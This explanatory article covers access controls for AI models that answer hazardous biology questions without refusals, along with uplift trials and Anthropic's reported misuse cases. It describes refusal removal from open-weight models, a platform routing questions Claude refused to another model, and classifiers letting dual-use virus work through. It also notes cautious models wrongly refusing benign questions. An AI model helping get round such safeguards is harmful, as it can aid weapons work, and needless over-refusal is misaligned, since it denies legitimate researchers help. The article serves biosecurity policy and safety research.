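# Access controls for general-purpose AI models that answer unrestricted questions

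## What is a model that answers without refusals?

General-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers usually train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An unrestricted model is a model, or a version of one, that answers without such refusals in at least one hazardous field. Developers need some unrestricted models for testing, and scientists need others for their work. Several thousand others exist because people altered model files that anyone can download. Access controls are the technical and legal means of deciding who can get which answers from which model.

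### How a model acquires knowledge, and then refusals

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between many simple processing units, loosely as synapses do in a brain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In the main stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, mostly text and images from the internet. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make that mistake less likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

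A language model learns facts during training, which consists largely of predicting the next piece of a text. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, it has to learn some chemistry. Saying that a model "knows" something means only that its weights let it produce correct answers. The file of weights has no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could find and delete.

After pre-training, developers adjust the model again using demonstrations and human ratings of its answers, and they reward it for declining certain requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "legions of workers" who do the instructing. Developers can then put a filter around the finished model. The filter is a program separate from the model's weights that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them.

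Because of this order of events, a model that refuses a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about a counter-terrorism test of AI models, treats what information a model contains and what its answers will include as separate questions. Researchers also measure the two separately. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of a model's biological knowledge from tests of whether it answers when asked, and introduces a test of the second kind.

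Whether a model refuses a question can have little to do with whether it could answer it, as two OpenAI models show. GPT-5.5, a general product, refuses many advanced biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is the same model with some further training in the life sciences, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Rosalind scored 81.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% on a set of unpublished questions about hazardous biology, so most of Rosalind's knowledge was already in GPT-5.5. Researchers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models after training, a technique called unlearning, but the *International AI Safety Report* found that this has so far been hard to do robustly.

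### Three origins of unrestricted models

The least visible unrestricted models are the ones developers keep for themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, that exists during training. Testers need it because if a model declines a question about virology, for example, they can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic found that refusals made the scores on several of its biological and chemical tests misleadingly low, so it used the helpful-only version's scores instead. It also gives outside evaluators versions with and without the training against harmful answers. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the hazardous tasks, so refusal does not seem easy to remove completely.

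Other versions go to vetted customers. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations that it has checked, and since 11 September 2026 eligible organisations anywhere in the world can apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these safeguards.

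"Unrestricted" is relative for these products. GPT-Rosalind answers advanced biology questions, but OpenAI still trains it to refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon. OpenAI automatically blocks unsafe answers from its mass-market models as they are produced, but for GPT-Rosalind it relies instead on choosing its customers, monitoring, and being able to revoke access.

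The third group consists of models whose weights anyone can download and whose refusals somebody has removed. Michigan Public reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face, a repository where developers publish models, listed over 6,000 such models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by the AI safeguards researcher Stephen Casper, gives a total of about 7,000. These counts of published models don't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them. People who study extremism or computer crime have legitimate reasons to want such models. Police, for instance, can use one to simulate a possible attack.

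Some models need little alteration to answer without refusals. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports on 52 models from ten developers, which the biosecurity group SecureBio tested with 398 questions that a model ought to refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, and the least cautious refused under 10%. Many of the permissive models were old or small, which is somewhat reassuring. But even with its original training intact, the best-scoring model with downloadable weights refused fewer than half of the questions.

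### Hosted and open-weight models

The most important fact about a model for access control is whether users hold its weights. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and users send questions and receive answers without receiving the weights. The operator can see what people ask, add filters at any time, close accounts, or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy. A person with suitable hardware can run it offline, where the developer cannot see the questions. That person can also change the weights. There are intermediate arrangements, such as letting customers train a hosted model further without giving them the file. A cloud company can also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service. Its customers don't handle the weights, but the company's filters apply only to those customers, because everyone else can still get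 the file.

These models are often called "open source", which overstates how open they are. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still adapt it, however, which is what matters for misuse. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against users the developer cannot see. Özcan and colleagues give the example of the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited.

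Publication is also irreversible. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which will put off casual users, but people keep the copies they have already made. If the developer discovers a flaw a month later, it can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

Open weights can still be worthwhile despite these risks. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries build on work they could never have afforded. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that, for a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

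However, open-weight models do not stay weak. The same assessment, which covers evidence up to December 2025, put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models, and SecureBio later put the gap at around four months. Both figures are for general ability, and the gap in hazardous knowledge may differ somewhat. If they are roughly right, a company that blocks a dangerous answer on its own hosted model keeps that answer scarce for about four months to a year, unless the developers of open-weight models also take measures.

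### Dual-use knowledge and uplift

Access to dangerous knowledge is hard to control because much of it is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but could also be used to cause harm. SecureBio gives the example of vaccine production, whose methods also apply to producing harmful viruses. Similarly, research that predicts how a pathogen will evolve helps health agencies prepare but could also expose gaps in human immunity.

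Marshall and colleagues deal with this by sorting biology into three tiers. The narrowest is knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should withhold from almost everyone. The second is dual-use research, which should be available to verified scientists but not to the general public. The third is everything else, which is most of biology, and models should always answer questions about it, including general questions that touch on a frightening subject. The boundaries are the judgments of 15 specialists with doctorates, who had to agree on each test question, and Marshall and colleagues describe the edge of the dangerous zone as a gradient. The project has not yet produced a comparable sorting of chemical, radiological or nuclear questions, though SecureBio plans one.

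Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other resources they could have used. An answer may sound dangerous but provide little uplift if anyone can find the same recipe with a search engine, or none if it is confident but wrong. Measuring uplift requires comparing two groups of people. In trials that Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The uplift is the gap between the two groups' plans.

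A new open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with the internet of 2020 but almost none compared with the open-weight models people already have. Regulators and developers call the risk added beyond those existing models marginal risk. A long series of releases can raise the danger considerably even if each one passes a test of marginal risk, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report* also notes.

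### Where access can be controlled

Some vaccines, such as the one against measles, contain a live virus that researchers have weakened so that it prepares the immune system without causing the disease. Asking how scientists weaken a virus for a vaccine is harmless, and a school textbook explains the idea. A vaccine developer would go on to ask which changes weakened a particular virus and how likely they are to reverse. The answers are useful for making a safe vaccine, but they are also relevant to what made the virus dangerous.

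**Training data.** Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the data before training. If a developer removed the specialist papers on weakened viruses, the model could still explain the idea behind the measles vaccine, which encyclopaedias and newspapers also cover, but its answers about the particular virus would be vague or wrong. A vaccine developer would lose as much as an attacker, and removing the model's refusals would not restore the detail, because the model never learned it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours, which is a problem when the hazardous part is a small area of a useful science. As a less drastic option for the most sensitive data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes grading biological data by hazard and keeping the most hazardous in secure facilities,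 where approved researchers can run their programs on it but cannot take the records away.

**Weights.** The developer also decides whether to publish the model's weights, and must protect them from theft if it doesn't. If the weights are published, people can ask the vaccine question on their own laptops instead of through a company's servers, and can alter the model first. The unaltered model gives the same answer either way. A stolen model would be as hard to control as a published one, and probably more capable. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights, although research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

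**Individual answers.** The operator of a hosted model can judge each exchange as it happens, using the model's own trained refusals or safeguard classifiers, which are separate screening programs like the ones around Claude Fable. The textbook question should pass, but the follow-up about a dangerous virus might be refused or sent to a less capable model that answers in general terms. Mistakes are most likely with questions like the follow-up. SecureBio found that most of the acceptable questions that cautious models wrongly refused were closely related to a dangerous topic, and few were about plainly benign biology.

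A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same words, and a filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish between them. Trusted-access schemes therefore base access on who the user is. A vaccine institute that has proved its identity and purpose gets a detailed answer about a particular virus, while an anonymous account gets an outline. The security of these schemes depends on how well the company checks applicants and whether the institute keeps its logins safe.

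These controls suit general-purpose models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that specialised biological models, which work on genetic sequences, have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse requests, so preventing their misuse depends mostly on external controls.

**Physical materials.** Controls on answers and users do not stop a person who runs an altered model at home. That person may still lack information the developer left out of the training data, and laboratory work on a virus also requires samples, equipment and often made-to-order DNA. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. These checks begin only when someone places an order, so the student and the vaccine developer both get complete answers to their questions. The checks work the same way whether the buyer learned from a hosted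 model, an altered one or a library book. The *International AI Safety Report* judges it difficult to assess how far such material barriers still hold back someone who has good instructions.

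## What could its answers add for someone seeking mass casualties?

Most of the information in a model's answers about weapons comes from published text, and a determined person could find much of it without a model. The case for controlling the answers therefore depends on what a model adds to the published facts, and on whether that addition matters to an attacker who still needs skill, materials and a way to deliver the weapon.

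The debate is mostly about biology. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), is that a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, while the effects of other weapons tend to stay local.

### Why answers matter when the facts are public

Published information about a hazardous subject is usually scattered over many papers, some of which contradict each other. A model can draw on all of them in one answer and explain the subject at the level of the person asking. It can also bring up things the person did not know to ask about, which a search engine rarely does because it responds to the words someone types.

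Written instructions are little help when something goes wrong that their author did not foresee, but a model can suggest causes from a description of the failure. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. The test consisted of questions and answers, so it shows that the advice is often good but not that a beginner could act on it.

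Someone can also question a model without explaining why they want the advice. A virologist may ask for a reason, and can refuse or call the police. The questions are fully private, though, only if the person runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without details. For example, once other countries learned that a fission bomb was possible, they knew that an effort to build one could succeed. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that anyone could look up, because an attacker has many options and benefits from learning which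 few are worth pursuing.

Attention hazards best explain why a model could be dangerous without revealing any secrets. A person who asks it to compare options is having it do a search that would otherwise have taken them months and might have led to a useless choice. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. A refusal that included an exact description of the withheld information could have this effect.

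His definition covers only true information. Models also make confident errors, and for an attacker an error can mean months of wasted work.

### Skill, materials and delivery

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues set out the sceptical view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Some worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, and others for universities and research institutes. They described a biological attack as a chain that runs from intention through laboratory work to release, with access to information near the start. None of the studies they reviewed that compared a model with the internet had found a statistically significant gain from the model. They also knew of no study that tested whether better information made the later steps more likely to succeed. They concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully add to the risk, though they did not rule out that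 later ones might.

Their finding about the models is two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since. The argument about the chain is less dated because it doesn't depend on how much information a model contains. The most detailed version of that argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes the production of the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's professional, state-backed staff still took five years to produce it. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another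 three years of testing, and the result still differed from the original.

On this account, tacit knowledge includes more than laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some of it is personal, and its owner may not be aware of having it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A secret programme would struggle to build this knowledge, because hiding from the authorities makes it harder for people to learn from each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon involves later stages, such as production and dissemination, that need different skills. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through this process.

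The difficulty starts much earlier for an untrained person. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes someone in an improvised laboratory who is unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Their experiments would fail, and they might not find out why for weeks, if ever.

Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that Aum had recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the attack killed 13 people. The case shows that money and scientific training are not enough, but it less clearly shows that information is unimportant. A group with money, staff and time but gaps in its expertise is the kind that a patient expert adviser might help most.

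### How well the replies hold up

A model may now be able to supply much of the missing know-how, because it gives step-by-step guidance and helps when a step fails. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without basic training can't tell good guidance from bad, and that AI-generated protocols have contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even with correct instructions, the user still has to acquire the manual skill and adjust for local conditions.

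As models get more accurate, a user's inability to check their advice becomes less of an obstacle. Greater accuracy does not make up for a lack of manual skill in the same way.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the idea of tacit knowledge more directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that safety assessments which rely on the idea create a false sense of security. They identify elements of success in technical projects that a model can describe in words, drawing partly on the history of an extremist who made his own explosives. They questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

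The dialogues tested the answers, but the dispute is about whether anybody could carry them out. Making an explosive is also an imperfect guide to working with living organisms. The dialogues therefore show that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down, but not how much of it a person can learn by reading.

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight participants in 2024. All of them did surprisingly well at basic tasks, including those who had only the internet. This suggests that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than sceptics think, but there was also no sign that the model helped. The trial was too small and its tasks too easy to support firm conclusions on either point, and larger trials have followed.

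An article from the University of Cambridge takes a middle position, that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. This seems about right, because the skill that a model can't teach matters less if equipment and suppliers take over more of the skilled work. Anthropic observes that materials and standard equipment have already become cheaper and easier to get.

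Another limit of the Soviet evidence, which people who cite it seldom mention, is that it comes from programmes trying to manufacture weapons for an army. A small group would not necessarily need to reproduce an entire military programme. The history is therefore good evidence of how slowly expertise spreads, but weaker evidence of how much expertise the least ambitious attack would need.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would focus policy on export controls and inspections, which disrupt a secret weapons programme regardless of what its members have read, and would regulate AI only after close study of what scientists can do with it in practice. Export controls and inspections are worth having whether or not AI helps such a programme. Waiting for the evidence is harder to defend for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a released model if the evidence shows it is dangerous.

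### Untrained people, trained scientists and state programmes

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks who is using the model.

Untrained people have the most to learn from a model and the least ability to use what they learn. They can't judge the answers, have no laboratory, and lack the habits that keep an experiment from failing. But there are so many of them that even a small rise in their chance of success could matter. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the lowering of barriers for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat, though the survey gathered informed opinions and did not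 measure the risk.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, tried to quantify attacks by individuals or teams of up to five who want to start an epidemic. He estimated what share of people in each of three groups could make a virus in a laboratory, first with little help from AI and then with a future system that coaches them well in both the laboratory work and the planning.

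| Group | Approximate size | Could succeed in a laboratory now | Could succeed with a strong AI coach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Given further assumptions about how many people would try, how many the police would stop and how often an attack would spread, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody takes countermeasures. In his central estimates, most of the added risk comes from the science graduates, who far outnumber the specialists and are much closer to being able to succeed than the general public.

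These estimates are judgements about something that has never happened, and Righetti gives a range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Someone who thinks coaching would do little for graduates can change that one number, which removes most of the increase.

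Trained scientists may get dangerous help from a model before beginners do. They know what to ask, they notice when an answer is wrong, and they already have the manual skills that a model can't supply. A specialist in exactly the right field has little to gain, but a scientist from a neighbouring field may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, and models most clearly exceed any one expert in their breadth across fields. If this is correct, a developer that waits for beginners to succeed in tests before adding safeguards will act too late. There are few such scientists and hardly any want to kill people, which is the usual objection, but this doesn't eliminate the risk. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001, Bruce Ivins, was an American biodefence researcher.

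State programmes already have scientists, laboratories and materials, so explanations of published facts add little. A model is more useful to them for work that would otherwise need extra staff, such as analysing data, writing software, drafting proposals and suggesting experiments. This may speed up a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. Withholding answers is least effective against states, which can use open-weight models or train their own.

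### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published what it believes is the first evidence from any company that its platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, all involving working scientists rather than untrained individuals. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm.

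| Subject | Who the users appeared to be | What the safeguards did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian virologists planning work at a military research institute | Blocked help with a grant application |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | An applicant for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | Allowed the request |
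| Venom toxins | A researcher with state support, looking for new medicines | Allowed most of the work |
| Other toxins | A researcher in a national public programme | Allowed most of the work |

The chikungunya request concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. It came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

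The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It considers the case a success for its classifiers, which prevented the researcher from using its stronger models for the work. But its older models still helped with research that its newer ones would have refused.

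A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted the entire orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, which raises the same dual-use problem as the vaccine developer's question.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it. It is meant to stop beginners from making known mass-casualty weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds with plausible medical uses. One of them asked Claude to be vague about the toxins' identity in progress reports, which looks suspicious but does not establish a purpose. None of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

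Anthropic could not determine what the scientists' work was for, and some of them may not have known either. The report cites Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Dustin Volz of the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

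### Disputes over the cases

Anthropic claims that scientists associated with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls for dual-use research, but explicitly says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Some readers went further than the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

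The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz doubts that one can infer a weapons programme. He told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens in question are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also study infectious disease for ordinary reasons, as the US military does to protect its troops. To judge the purpose of the work, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institution's connections, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

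Koblentz accepts that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a secret programme, but it could equally mean that scientists in blocked countries want the best tools for their careers. Gounder quotes an anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity who also found the cases compatible with that explanation. Because Anthropic blocks entire countries, an honest researcher in one of them has to conceal something to use Claude, so concealing one's location is weak evidence of bad intent. Asking for vagueness about the toxins is somewhat stronger evidence, because it has nothing to do with getting past a regional block.

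Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's account because the company withholds the details. Doing so protects people who may be innocent and avoids publishing hazardous information. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without questioning them. Anthropic also sells vetted access, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that such access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities.

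Several headlines overstated the safeguards by describing possible work on biological weapons as "blocked". According to the report, Anthropic's classifier allowed most or all of the work in three of the five cases, and the company banned the accounts afterwards. Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude helped are judgements from reading the conversations, and nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without it.

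## How much help have experiments measured?

In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to two groups of people, one with a model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Anthropic's five cases lacked this comparison.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more capable ones might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or their own ability made them succeed. The control group has no model but can use the internet, because an attacker without a model would still have a search engine. Researchers decide in advance what counts as success, and the people who score the work should not know which group it came from.

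Choosing the task is the hard part. Researchers can't let beginners practise on a dangerous virus, so they use harmless work that calls for similar skills. Some of these tasks have been so easy that most of the control group succeeded, which left a model little room to help. Others have been so hard that almost everybody failed, which makes the groups look alike even if the model helps a good deal.

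The early trials tested whether models helped with planning. In 2024, RAND asked experts, students and novices to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on similar work. Neither study found that the models of the time gave a statistically significant benefit, meaning one larger than chance would easily produce.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 planning trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other leading developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study it evidently did not count.

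### Novices at a computer

The largest effect so far comes from work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some participants could switch between several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. The others could search the web, but without AI summaries.

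Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to about one for every five. Accuracy, the share of answers that were right, rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

That is a large gain from a low base, and the assisted novices were still wrong most of the time. They also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were right about 45% of the time when they were completely confident of an answer.

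Experts took four of the tests with internet access but no models, and the novices with models beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices averaged 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, so the novices were failing to get good answers from the models or failing to use them.

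Models gave no advantage on one long virology design problem, where the assisted novices scored 53% and the control group 58%. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that not having to find it removed most of the models' benefit. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and selecting information, which fits Bostrom's account of attention hazards.

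The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific background answered six of the eight sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Alternation seems unlikely to have produced a fourfold effect, but ten people are a small sample of the public.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein, a standard three-day exercise. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Three of these five succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

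With groups of five, one person changes the result by 20 percentage points. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so these totals don't show what people could do without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the exercise was too easy to reveal differences between the groups, and that small trials should focus on recording where and why people fail. In preliminary runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

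The main laboratory evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the other 76 had only the internet.

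The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered the number of people who completed all three tasks as their main measure.

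Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
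| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. This was one of many comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the measure the researchers chose in advance.

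Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each step. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped more people start the tasks and make progress, but not to have helped more people finish.

### Four successes against five

So few people succeeded that a small change in their number would change the percentages considerably. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and the headline finding would have been that the models helped. The trial's P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore did not detect an effect, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

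Given five successes in the control group, about 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the models had doubled the success rate, so that ten people succeeded, the difference would still not have been significant.

Fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups, or about 14 people and 31, a difference that a trial of this size would have detected easily. Given the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

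Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability of a positive effect at about 85%. For completing all three core tasks, the same method gives a multiplier of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

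Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that about 14 would complete it with a model, and the interval runs from 7, which would mean the model reduced the number who succeeded, to 26. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true effect lies above the top of the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect, but poor evidence against a doubling.

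Some estimates of the danger depend mostly on large effects. Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, assumed in his model of bioterrorism that a strong AI coach would raise a science graduate's chance of making a virus from 1% to 11%. In the trial, the models of mid-2025 gave far less than an elevenfold improvement. This does not refute his assumption, however, because he was estimating the effect of a future system.

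The trial also left out many of the difficulties an attacker would face. The laboratory, equipment and materials were already there, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But they had only 156 hours and could not study between sessions, whereas a determined person might work for a year.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Novices gained a lot at the computer but little in the laboratory. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same generation of models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is probably true, but the two settings also differed in several other ways.

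Experts write test questions in technical language and include the facts needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory whose cells are dying may not know which facts matter, or even that there is a particular decision to make. The participants in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Even so, those who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells.

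Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the trial, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a joint study by SecureBio and RAND, analysed the trial's records again and found that another cause was the models' frequent bad advice. The study focused on the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before any bench work, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them. A person can do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited the models well.

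The trial's original records counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested right and wrong pieces together. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 people had used the right pieces in their last attempt, and that 29 of these had also used a suitable method. Only those 29 had a chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original count implied a success rate of 21%, which made manual skill appear to be the obstacle.

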